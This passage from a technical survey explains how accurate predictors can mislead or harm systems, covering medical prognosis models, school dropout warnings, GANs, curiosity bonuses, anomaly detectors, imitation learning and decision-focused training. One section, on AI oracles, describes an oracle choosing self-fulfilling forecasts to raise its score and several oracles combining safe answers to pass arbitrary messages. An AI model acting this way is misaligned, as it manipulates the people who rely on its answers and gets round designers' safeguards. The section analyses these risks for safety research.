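Hospitals that withhold treatment from patients with a poor prognosis can make that prognosis come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which a medical centre wants to reduce unnecessary radiotherapy for end-stage cancer patients. The centre trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so they go untreated. But fast-growing tumours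 also respond better to radiation, so these are the patients the treatment would have helped.

Suppose half the patients have each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy makes no difference to those with slow-growing ones. AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| Policy | Survival, slow tumours | Survival, fast tumours | Survival, all patients | AUC |
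|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 80% | 50% | 65% | 0.66 |
| Treat only slow tumours | 80% | 30% | 55% | 0.75 |

The model ranks patients better after deployment because withholding treatment has widened the gap between the two groups.

The main theorem of van Amsterdam and colleagues assumes that the treatment, the outcome and the patient feature each have only two values. It also assumes that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. The hospital now treats patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, which selects one group but not the other. Under these conditions, a model can harm a group of patients even though its AUC stays the same or rises.

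Two further results identify these models. If the treatment never lowers the probability of the predicted outcome in either group, and no outcome is certain, the AUC cannot fall. Harm occurs exactly when a group loses a treatment that helps it or gains one that hurts it. So if a hospital used to give everyone a treatment that helps both groups but now withholds it from patients with a poor prognosis, it harms those patients and the AUC does not fall. This is true however well the model ranked patients in the historical data.

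Good models can also appear to fail. Suppose a model correctly predicts that one group of patients has a 20% risk of a heart attack and another has a 10% risk. A hospital uses these predictions to give the first group a drug that halves their risk. Both groups now have a 10% risk, so the model's AUC drops to 0.5, no better than chance. If the hospital monitors only the AUC, it might withdraw the model even though using it helped prevent heart attacks.

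A change in AUC therefore means little without knowledge of the earlier policy. This table gives the conclusion for each case in the theorem's setting:

| Patients treated after deployment | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
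| | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

Checking calibration after deployment would have revealed a change in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the historical data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, the treatment stays the same or has no effect. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore made no difference to patients.

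Simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues produced harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, even when treatments were beneficial on average. The simulations show that the problem can occur without extreme assumptions, but not how often it occurs in hospitals. Real models also use many features, and earlier treatment policies were rarely uniform. But doctors do sometimes treat patients with a poor prognosis less aggressively. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for instance, is meant to help them avoid treatment they expect to be futile.

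The researchers recommend predicting each patient's outcome with and without treatment. To test whether a model helps, they suggest a cluster-randomised trial that gives only some care-givers access to the model and compares outcomes between the two groups' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is less reliable, because other aspects of care may have changed at the same time.

### Accurate warnings with little to act on

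Wisconsin used a dropout warning system in its public schools from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 features, such as test scores, family income and school size, to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using data on about 215,000 pupils.

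The system ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of pupils labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and under 70% of those labeled high-risk. The scores consistently understated the chance of graduating, but this matters little if schools use them only to decide whom to help first.

A high-risk label should ideally be a self-negating prophecy, since schools are supposed to help those pupils first. To test this, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below the threshold for that label, who were otherwise nearly alike. A high-risk label rather than a moderate-risk one raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. A moderate-risk label rather than a low-risk one raised it by an estimated 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

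These results are consistent with either no benefit or a substantial one. They apply only to pupils near the thresholds, in districts that logged in to the system at least once a year. An earlier randomised trial of a warning system in 73 schools found a small reduction in chronic absence after a year, but no effect on suspensions or low grades.

The lack of a clear effect may be due more to what schools did than to the predictions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did in response.

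Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also question whether schools needed individual predictions. They trained one model on all the features and another only on features of the school and district. Among the 11% of pupils each model scored lowest, 61% graduated on time for the first model and 68% for the second. An intervention that raises every pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, except where that chance is already close to 100%, will produce about the same number of extra graduates in either group. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions based on whole schools or districts are also easier to act on. They are useful for directing money to things like smaller classes, which no school can provide for a single pupil.

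This argument assumes that pupils with different risks benefit equally from help. If help does the most good for those at greatest risk, the more accurate model could still be worth having. Targeting whole schools also misses struggling pupils in successful districts. It works fairly well in Wisconsin because the state's districts are so segregated by income and race that five schools account for a tenth of all dropouts. The researchers caution against applying it to places such as New York City.

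More accurate scores for a group did not mean more help for it either. Among pupils with an 80% graduation rate, White pupils had scores of about 0.35 and non-White pupils about 0.6. The non-White pupils' scores were closer to that rate, but a school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have started with the White pupils.

### Predictors that could choose among outcomes

When a forecast affects the outcome, more than one value can be accurate, and accuracy alone does not determine which one a system publishes. Suppose that if a system forecasts a 2% chance that a bank will fail, depositors stay calm and 2% of such banks fail. If it forecasts 99%, depositors start a run and 99% of such banks fail. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected squared loss is 0.0196 for the first and 0.0099 for the second. A system that optimised its score by accounting for the effect of its forecasts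 would publish the 99% forecast and start the run.

AI safety researchers discuss this problem for oracles, hypothetical AI systems that only answer questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle rewarded for answers that come true may phrase its answers to make them come true. But people who ask about future risks usually want to prevent what the oracle predicts.

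Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which earns its reward only when nobody reads its answer. After the oracle answers, a random process occasionally triggers an erasure event $E$. In that case the answer stays hidden, and an automatic system later compares it with what happened. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. If $F$ is the quantity in question, $o$ the answer and $S$ a proper scoring rule (with higher scores for better answers), the reward is

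$$I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. The best answer is therefore $\mathbb E[F\mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ if nobody reads the answer. In the example of the infection, the oracle would answer 30%, which is the useful warning.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the incentive to manipulate disappears because the reward does not depend on what happens after people read an answer. The answer can still influence people, but the oracle has no incentive to choose it for that influence.

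Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a small neural network on the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company might earn 6 if nobody read the forecast. If people did read it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network, a counterfactual oracle, learned to predict 6. Publishing this forecast raised the actual profit to 7.8, so an investor who wanted to know what the company would earn would get a wrong answer. An oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication could have predicted 10.5 and been exactly right.

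The design also needs several assumptions:

- The automatic scoring system must work without people and resist manipulation.
- Someone must still carry out the event in question after an erasure. An oracle can learn whether a treatment works only if doctors test the treatment even when they cannot read its answer.
- Nobody may put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.
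- The system must actually maximise this reward, and must not value anything that happens after it shuts down.

Rare erasures also make training slow. If 1% of questions lead to an erasure, an oracle needs about 100,000 questions to learn from 1,000 outcomes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant that erases answers only in the world model the system uses for planning. This avoids losing real answers, but the forecasts depend on how well the model represents a world where nobody reads them.

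Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. This makes manipulation harder, but people always read the answer, so the oracle can still choose a self-fulfilling one. The method suits questions whose best answer stays the same after publication. The list is also less protective if several oracles work together, because two individually safe 5-bit answers can together convey any of 1,024 messages.

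In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suggest that large language models may work as predictive models of the world, and that developers could use them safely by asking for the right predictions, such as what human researchers would write. They advise against asking a model to predict the output of other AI systems, because those systems might be unsafe.

Their proposal assumes that the model is myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as accurate as possible instead of choosing early outputs that make later ones easier to predict. This excludes some kinds of steering, but in the bank example a single forecast affects its own outcome, so a myopic system could still cause the run by predicting it. Training on existing text gives a model no opportunity to influence what it predicts, because the text is already written. The opportunity arises if developers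 reward a model for forecasts that come true after publication.

Hubinger and colleagues also require the model to represent what it predicts as something fixed and physical, which they compare to the view from a set of cameras. For a language model, the cameras are the process that collects its training text. Developers can specify only what these cameras record, not the facts behind it. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the document as a report from a particular research organisation, it wrote a text claiming to contain a full solution, but this shows only what such a report might claim. A further risk is that a model asked for a very unlikely document might infer that an advanced AI wrote it and imitate that AI instead of a human.

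The researchers are also unsure whether models can still be described as predictors after reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the feedback depends on how people react to an answer, the answer can again influence its own score.

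## Roles in which a perfect predictor defeats the purpose

A perfect predictor can defeat a system's purpose even if its predictions affect nothing outside the system. Some systems learn from a component's errors, so they have nothing to learn from if it makes none. In others, a component accurately predicts what people say or do, but the designers needed something else from it, such as true answers or good practice for a robot.

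### Discriminators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks with opposed objectives. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability $D(x)$ that an image $x$ is real. If $P_r$ is the distribution of real images and $P_g$ that of generated ones, training adjusts the discriminator to raise

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim P_r}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb E_{x\sim P_g}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

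and the generator to lower it. The best discriminator is $D^*(x)=P_r(x)/(P_r(x)+P_g(x))$. With this discriminator, the formula measures how different the two distributions are, so it seems sensible to train the discriminator as well as possible before each update to the generator.

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explains why, in practice, the generator's updates get worse as the discriminator improves. Real images and generated images each occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. The two sets hardly overlap, much as two curves on a sheet of paper usually meet only at isolated points. A perfect discriminator can therefore output 1 for real images and 0 for generated ones, and stay constant in the neighbourhood of almost every image.

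Suppose images were points on a line, with every real image at 0 and every generated one at 5. A perfect discriminator outputs 0 for everything near 5. Moving the generated images to 4.9 improves them, but the output stays at 0, so the generator receives no gradient. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that if the discriminator and its slope are within $\varepsilon$ of perfect, the generator's gradient is smaller than $M\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, where $M$ limits how strongly the generator's output responds to its parameters. To test this, they froze a partly trained generator and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator sometimes reached full accuracy in under 50 iterations, and the generator's gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 iterations.

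A common alternative is for the generator to minimise $-\log D(x)$. Its gradients do not vanish, but in the same experiment they grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and the updates made the images worse. Developers therefore needed a good discriminator but had to keep it from becoming too accurate.

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, removed this restriction by changing the loss. Their method replaces the discriminator with a critic $f$, which may output any number but whose slope can never exceed 1. Training the critic maximises

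$$\mathbb E_{x\sim P_r}[f(x)]-\mathbb E_{x\sim P_g}[f(x)]$$

On the line, the best critic is $f(x)=-x$. The scores of real and generated images then differ by 5, which is the distance between them, and moving the generated images to 4.9 raises their score by 0.1. A better critic gives a more reliable gradient, so developers "can (and should)" train it to the optimum. The fault was therefore in the original loss, which rewarded confident classification, although the generator needed a direction in which to move its images. The first implementation limited the slope by clipping the critic's parameters, which the paper calls "a clearly terrible way" to do so.

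### Curiosity bonuses

An agent exploring a maze or a video game may act for a long time before it earns any reward. Curiosity-driven exploration adds a bonus equal to the error of a learned model that predicts what the agent will observe next. The bonus draws the agent to unfamiliar places, and the model learns from what the agent finds there. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) trained agents on this bonus alone, and they learned to play many Atari games. The study attributes this to game designers leading players from one new thing to the next, so that novelty and progress often coincide.

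If the model were perfect from the start, the bonus would always be zero and these agents would have no reason to explore. With pure noise, the bonus never goes away. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that the bonus relies on the error for a given observation falling as the model learns, which doesn't happen with a television that shows a random picture at every step.

Suppose an agent receives a bonus equal to its squared prediction error at each step. If the error for a new corridor starts at 1 and halves with each visit, the total bonus from the corridor can never exceed 2. A screen that turns black or white at random has a best forecast of one half and a squared error of 0.25 every time, so its total bonus reaches 25 after 100 steps and keeps growing at the same rate. An agent that maximises its total bonus will stay in front of the screen.

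In the 2018 study, learning slowed drastically when such a television was added to a maze, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. According to the study, this can also happen in an environment that isn't random, because a model that is too simple or sees only part of the situation also makes errors that never go away.

An early remedy is to reward the reduction in error instead of the error itself. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. The corridor then yields rewards of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, while the screen yields none once the forecast has settled at one half. The reduction is hard to measure, however, because a noisy error can fall by chance.

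The choice of bonus can greatly affect how well the model learns. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested two of Schmidhuber's 1991 bonuses on a grid of 900 cells, half of them predictable and half showing a new random pattern of 200 bits on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the model's average error on the predictable cells was 7.11 with one bonus and 2.94 with the other. The lowest possible error on the random cells is 7.07, so with the worse bonus, the model did about as badly on the predictable cells as the best possible model would do on the random ones.

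### Detectors that rely on failed reconstruction

Factories want to detect defects they have never seen, so they often have only normal examples to train on. A common solution is an autoencoder, a network whose encoder $g$ compresses an input $x$ of $n$ numbers into a shorter code and whose decoder $h$ tries to rebuild the input from it. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error

$$s(x)=\frac1n\,\lVert x-h(g(x))\rVert^2$$

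Training minimises the reconstruction error on normal examples, in the hope that the error will stay high for anything else. A network that copied every input would have a perfect training loss but would also give every defect a score of zero.

*BoRAD* (Hoang, Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) describes this "identical shortcut" as a particular danger when one model has to cover many kinds of product. The model then needs enough capacity to reconstruct a wide range of normal images, and copying the input is an easy way to do that. Too much compression causes a different failure, in which the model rebuilds one product with the features of another. *BoRAD* adds training terms that reduce variation among similar inputs while keeping different products apart. On a standard set of industrial images, its average detection score was 86.2, only slightly above the 86.0 of the best earlier method in the comparison.

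*Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (2024) argues that an autoencoder cannot learn to copy every input if its code has fewer than half as many numbers as the layer before it. But a detector can miss dangerous anomalies even if it doesn't copy every input.

Suppose three thermometers on a machine normally agree on a temperature between 20 and 30 degrees. An autoencoder whose code is a single number can encode their average and reconstruct all three readings from it. Its anomaly score is the mean squared error of the reconstruction. If the thermometers read 20, 25 and 30, the reconstruction is 25 for each and the score is 16.7, which reveals a faulty sensor. If a fire raises all three to 500 degrees, the reconstruction is perfect and the score is zero, so the fire goes undetected.

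*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that every optimally trained linear autoencoder has this weakness, because it perfectly reconstructs some inputs arbitrarily far from the training data. The paper also reports similar failures in nonlinear networks, including on real images. More training on normal data would not help with the thermometers, since the loss on that data is already zero. A network that copies every input has the same training loss as an ideal detector, and the two differ only on inputs that training never includes. Some methods therefore create artificial anomalies and train the network to restore the original.

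The problem persists in larger models. According to *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026), language models that reconstruct their input remain prone to copying it because they have so many parameters. The paper's method instead has the model predict the next data from earlier data, so the model cannot copy the answer from its input. This still works only if the model predicts faults badly. If a leak made memory use grow steadily, a perfect forecaster would predict the growth and raise no alarm.

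### Imitating human mistakes

Language models first learn to predict text that people have written, including the mistakes in it. Suppose 70% of the texts that answer a question repeat a myth and 30% give the correct answer. A model that gives the myth a probability of 70% has an expected logarithmic loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. A model that gives the myth a probability of 1% is far more truthful, but its loss is 3.2. If the system always outputs the most likely answer, the perfect predictor will repeat the myth every time.

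*TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark for falsehoods that models learn by imitating human text, concluded that scaling up models was unlikely to solve the problem. It found that the large models of the time, answering without examples, were much less truthful than people. The same reasoning applies to other kinds of imitation. A perfect predictor of code would continue a carelessly written program with the bugs its author would probably have made. A perfect copy of a human driver would avoid the compounding errors that come from imperfect copying, but it would still speed if the driver did.

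That conclusion was about scale, and developers have since relied heavily on further training with other objectives. Training on human preferences rewards answers that judges like, and training on tasks with checkable solutions rewards correct answers. Neither rewards a model for making mistakes as often as people do. Such training can change a model's behavior a lot. In 2025 experiments by Sinha and colleagues, for example, reinforcement learning stopped Qwen3 models from following earlier mistakes with more. Those mistakes were in simple sums, however, so the result is only weak evidence about popular myths.

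Learning from preferences also brings back human mistakes. If most judges believe a myth, they will mark it as the better answer, and a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly will score the myth above the truth. Checks that don't depend on opinion, such as running a program against tests, avoid this but exist only for some tasks. TruthfulQA also warns that a model can do well on the benchmark without being truthful in a specialised field.

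### Simulated people as training partners

Training robots around real people is slow and can be dangerous, so developers often use simulated people instead. They usually judge a simulation by how closely it resembles recorded human behaviour. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the most realistic simulation is also the best for training robots.

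The researchers built eight models of motorway drivers. Three followed traffic rules with parameters largely taken from recordings or the literature, three were neural networks trained on recordings, and two accelerated and steered at random. For a second task, in which a person hands an object to a robot, they built six models of the giver. They trained three separate robot policies with each model, then tested every policy with all the models for that task. The test versions of the models came from different recordings than the training versions.

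Let $R_i$ be the average test reward of the policy trained with model $i$, and let $\hat i$ be the model that a given measure rates as most realistic or varied. The study scores the measure by its scaled regret,

$$\frac{\max_i R_i-R_{\hat i}}{\max_i R_i-\min_i R_i}$$

which is 0 if the measure picks the best training partner and 1 if it picks the worst. Most of the measures first compress each trajectory into a few numbers, and the researchers tried 16 ways of doing this for driving and 14 for handovers.

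| Measure | Regret, driving | Regret, handover |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance (difference in means and covariances) | 0.00 to 0.85 | 1.00 in every setting |
| Density (how closely simulated behaviour clusters around real behaviour) | 0.01 to 0.85 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| Coverage (share of real behaviour with a simulated example nearby) | 0.00 to 0.61 | 1.00 in all settings but one |
| Average divergence of features such as speed | 0.00 | 1.00 |

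No measure was reliable on both tasks. The average divergence picked the best partner for driving but the worst for handovers. Judging by eye, the researchers also considered that handover partner one of the two most human-like models. The scaled regret doesn't show how much worse it was, because a value of 1 means only that it came last out of six.

The driving result raises doubts about average divergence as a measure of realism. The model with the lowest average divergence had a crash rate of 63%, while the three rule-based models almost never crashed and looked more like real traffic. Matching the overall distribution of speeds and distances evidently does not make a simulated driver realistic. Part of the apparent mismatch between usefulness and realism therefore comes from how realism was measured.

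A second comparison avoids this problem. When the test drivers followed a rule-based model called IDM, the policy trained with IDM drivers earned an average reward of 26.9. Policies trained with five of the other models, including the three neural networks with high crash rates, all earned more. Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult partners can teach a policy to cope with more situations. But difficulty alone was not enough, since the two random models crashed even more often and were poor training partners.

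With unlimited training, no policy could beat one optimised for the test drivers. The IDM result therefore probably reflects limited practice, since each driving policy trained for only 40,000 steps and IDM drivers rarely do anything dangerous. Small differences between the training and test versions may also have contributed.

The test partners were also simulated, so tests with real people might rank the training partners differently. Each policy's average reward included tests with the two random driver models and the crash-prone neural networks, which favours policies prepared for erratic driving. The study's baseline for "random" selection is the average regret of the measures, not the average result of choosing a model at random, so comparisons with it need care.

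### Advisers and the people who overrule them

A person who works with an automated adviser can accept its answer or solve the problem alone. Suppose the person is right 90% of the time on every kind of case and knows how reliable the adviser is on each one. If $c(x)$ is the adviser's chance of being right on case $x$ and $h$ is the person's, the best possible team accuracy is

$$\mathbb E\big[\max\{c(x),\,h\}\big]$$

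whereas the adviser's own accuracy is $\mathbb E[c(x)]$.

| Adviser | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 80% of every kind of case | 80% | 90% |
| Right on 98% of one half and 50% of the other | 74% | 94% |
| Always right | 100% | 100% |

The first adviser is more accurate than the second but contributes nothing, because the person does better on every case. The second handles half of the cases very well and leaves the rest to the person. Raising its accuracy on the difficult half from 50% to 80% would not help the team, and would hurt it if accuracy on the easy half fell as a result.

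*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) proposes training the adviser directly for the team's expected performance, given the person's skill and the cost of mistakes. This improved expected performance on several real datasets from high-stakes fields, and the most accurate model was not always the best teammate. The paper also discusses the shortcomings of current optimisation methods for such objectives. In the formula above, for instance, the slope is zero wherever the adviser is worse than the person, so gradient descent does not improve the adviser there, even if a large enough improvement would help the team.

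These gains depend on people knowing when to overrule the adviser. If they accepted every answer, the team would be exactly as accurate as the adviser, and the first adviser in the table would be better than the second. Evidence from actual users is mixed. People in the earlier 150-decision experiment learned where their adviser failed, but the doctors in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues corrected little of the algorithm's bias.

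### Perfect components and better ones

A perfect adviser would improve any team that trusted it, and a perfect simulation of people would be an excellent training partner given enough practice. In these roles, accuracy misleads only when developers use it to choose between imperfect components, because it does not measure whether their errors fall where the system can tolerate them. The same was true of the dynamics models in Lambert and colleagues' experiments. Developers can still aim for accuracy in the long term, as long as they compare the available components by their effect on the system.

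A perfect text predictor would repeat myths, a reconstructor that copied everything would detect no anomalies, and a perfect discriminator would stop a GAN with the original loss from learning. More accuracy cannot solve these problems, so developers have to change the loss or the component's role. Forecasts that alter their own outcomes can also belong here, since an accurate forecast may be harmful. Whether curiosity bonuses belong here depends on why the agent explores. If it explores to learn a model of the world, a bonus of zero correctly indicates that nothing is left to learn, but an agent that still has to find a goal needs another incentive to explore.

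## Training components on the system's objective

A developer who can measure a component's effect on the system can also train the component on that measure, so that its remaining errors do little harm. If a planner acts on the component's predictions, the developer can score the resulting plan. If the system is a chain of differentiable models, the developer can backpropagate the final loss through all of them. Neither method usually works for a pipeline of language models and search tools, so developers need another way to give each component a training signal that reflects its effect on the system.

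### Decision-focused training

Suppose a planner has to choose the cheapest plan $w$ from a set $S$ of possible plans, such as routes through a city. The vector $c$ lists the cost of each road, and $w$ marks the roads that a plan uses, so the plan costs $c\cdot w$. The planner doesn't know $c$. A learned component predicts it as $\hat c$, and the planner takes $w^*(\hat c)$, the plan that would be cheapest if the prediction were right. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed training the predictor on the decision loss

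$$\ell_{\text{decision}}(\hat c,c)=c\cdot w^*(\hat c)-c\cdot w^*(c)$$

This is the regret of the chosen plan, calculated with the true costs. Researchers call the approach decision-focused training.

For example, suppose two routes really take 20 and 22 minutes.

| Predicted times | Sum of squared errors | Route taken | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.1 and 20.9 | 2.42 | 22 minutes | 2 |
| 40 and 44 | 884 | 20 minutes | 0 |

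As in the earlier example of regret on two roads, only the order of the predictions matters to the planner.

A perfect forecast would have zero loss of either kind, so minimising the two losses can produce different models only when the model cannot be perfect. Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this with 20 observations of two roads whose costs are curved functions of a single feature. The model can fit only straight lines. Lines that minimise squared error follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the planner chooses the wrong road for a range of feature values. Lines that minimise the decision loss fit the data very poorly, but they cross where the true costs do, and the planner chooses the right road for every observation in the training data.

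The same reasoning applies to collecting data. In an example from the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), one route always costs 1 and the cost of the other depends on a feature that ranges from 0 to 8. The two costs are equal when the feature is near 1. When it is above 4, the right choice is already obvious, so more observations there would improve the forecast without improving any decision. Observations between 0 and 2 would help much more.

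### A loss with no useful slope

Gradient descent cannot minimise the decision loss directly. In the example, lowering the first prediction from 21.1 to 21.0 leaves the loss at 2, and so does every further reduction until the prediction drops below 20.9, when the loss jumps to 0. The slope of the loss is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Liu shows that this is true of linear planning problems in general, and that averaging over uncertain costs does not remove the flat regions.

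The error rate of a classifier has the same defect, and Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that it is a special case of the decision loss. Their remedy is also a surrogate loss, called SPO+. To derive it, add and subtract $2\hat c\cdot w^*(\hat c)$ in the cost of the chosen plan. Two inequalities then follow:

$$\begin{aligned}\ell_{\text{decision}}(\hat c,c)&\le\max_{w\in S}\,(c-2\hat c)\cdot w+2\,\hat c\cdot w^*(\hat c)-c\cdot w^*(c)\\&\le\max_{w\in S}\,(c-2\hat c)\cdot w+2\,\hat c\cdot w^*(c)-c\cdot w^*(c)\end{aligned}$$

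The first inequality holds because the maximum over all plans is at least the value for the chosen plan. The second holds because $w^*(\hat c)$ minimizes the predicted cost, so the predicted cost of $w^*(c)$ is at least as high. The last expression is the SPO+ loss, which is convex in $\hat c$ and never below the decision loss.

With two routes, the SPO+ loss depends only on the predicted gap $g$, which is the predicted time of the slower route minus that of the faster one. For true times of 20 and 22 minutes, the loss is $\max(0,\,2-2g)$. Predictions of 21.1 and 20.9 have a gap of −0.2 and a loss of 2.4, which now has a slope. With a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent moves the predictions to 20.9 and 21.1, which puts the routes in the right order. Two more steps move them to 20.5 and 21.5, where the loss reaches zero. The loss is zero only when the predicted gap is at least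 half the true one, a margin requirement similar to that of the hinge loss.

*Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) describes SPO+ as one of the earliest and most widely used losses of this kind. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimising it also minimises the expected decision loss if the distribution is fully known and the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their mean. Travel times may not be symmetric, since a traffic jam can add an hour to a short trip, far more than light traffic could save.

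The method is also slow. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) points out that each gradient requires solving the planning problem again. With 10,000 training examples and 100 passes through them, the problem must be solved a million times. That takes little computation if the problem is choosing between two routes, but a lot if it is planning routes for a fleet of delivery vans.

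### When it helps

In Elmachtoub and Grigas's shortest-path experiments, the advantage of their SPO+ method generally grew as the model became less able to represent the true costs. A linear model trained with SPO+ made better decisions than a random forest, which is much more flexible, even when the true costs were highly nonlinear.

Many alternatives have followed. A survey by Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), also titled *Decision-Focused Learning*, tested eleven methods on seven problems. According to *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems* (2025), SPO+ has generally produced very good decisions in such comparisons, so the advantage newer methods offer is often speed. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) compared its own method with SPO+ and QPTL, another established method, on three sets of generated data for a matching task. The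 new method reached low regret much earlier than either. QPTL sometimes matched or slightly beat the new method's final regret, but took far longer. The paper introduced the matching task, so the other methods had not previously been tuned on it.

If the model class contains the true relationship, ordinary squared loss can be the better choice. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* cites a result by Hu and colleagues that squared loss learns faster in this case, and concludes that decision-focused methods are mainly useful for misspecified models. Liu explains that the step from predictions to decisions filters out information. In the example of the two routes, squared loss measures how far off each prediction was, while the decision loss depends only on whether the order was right and how much worse the wrong route would be. Ignoring the other information helps a model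 that cannot fit everything, but wastes data if the model can.

Researchers also understand these methods best for problems where the objective is linear in the costs and the predictor only has to get the average costs right. The shop that had to order before it knew its demand needed the 75th percentile of demand instead of the average, but one number was still enough. Liu cites examples with several products in which no single forecast of demand leads to the best orders, so the predictor has to supply a distribution.

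*DFF* (2025) also objects that training from scratch on the decision loss may fail to converge, and that the predictions can lose their physical meaning. It therefore fine-tunes an existing predictor for the decision. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest combining the decision loss with squared error, which would also discourage forecasts such as 40 and 44 minutes.

### Trials in public health

Two health programmes have tried these ideas outside simulations. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit organisation, sends recorded health advice by telephone to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and health workers can call only a few each week to encourage them. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses whom to call. A neural network predicts how likely each woman is to listen next week, with and without a call, and a planner turns these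 probabilities into a priority score.

In ordinary two-stage training, the network learns to maximise the likelihood of past listening records. In decision-focused training, gradients pass back through the planner, and the network learns to maximise an estimate, calculated from past records, of how much listening the resulting calls would produce. Verma and colleagues randomly assigned 9,000 women to three equal groups. One group received no calls, and in each of the other two, health workers called 300 women a week for six weeks. The women to call were selected using a network trained in two stages in one group and a decision-focused network in the other. Compared with the group without calls, the cumulative decline in listening was 31% smaller with decision-focused training and 10% smaller with two-stage training.

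That is a large difference, but Verma and colleagues report no significance test for it. Such figures may also vary a good deal between trials. In an earlier trial with 23,003 women, a two-stage system reduced the decline by 32%, about as much as the decision-focused one did later. The two trials differed in size and length, so the comparison is rough.

Listening is itself a proxy for health. A woman counted as engaged if she listened to one message for more than 30 seconds in a week. A later study therefore examined health by comparing women who had received calls chosen by the decision-focused system with similar women who had received no calls. The women who received calls were more likely to still be taking calcium supplements after the birth. The result for iron was weaker and could more easily be due to chance. Because the comparison group received no calls, the study is evidence that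 the calls helped, but not that any particular way of training the network is better.

Chung, Bayoh and colleagues designed a decision-focused system that Sierra Leone's government has used to distribute free medicines (*Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, 2026). The system predicts demand at each health facility, then divides the available stock to minimise unmet demand. Its training gives more weight to facilities that are likely to run short, because forecasting errors matter little at well-stocked ones. In 2023, the government introduced the system in 5 of its 16 districts, chosen at random. Consumption of the medicines in those districts was an estimated 19% higher than it would have been without the system. The evaluation used consumption as a proxy for unmet demand because nobody records the patients who leave without medicine.

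The trial does not isolate the effect of the training loss. The new system replaced a spreadsheet that missed seasonal changes in demand. It also pooled data across facilities and used population estimates where records were poor. Any of these changes could account for much of the gain. Chung and colleagues did find that their training method outperformed existing approaches on held-out historical data.

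### Weighting the loss by human costs

A simpler way to bring the system's objective into training is to weight the ordinary loss. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer can multiply the loss on every X-ray with pneumonia by 99. Autor, Caplin and colleagues found in *Misaligned by Design* (2025) that this common practice can make a model worse, even when measured by the weighted loss.

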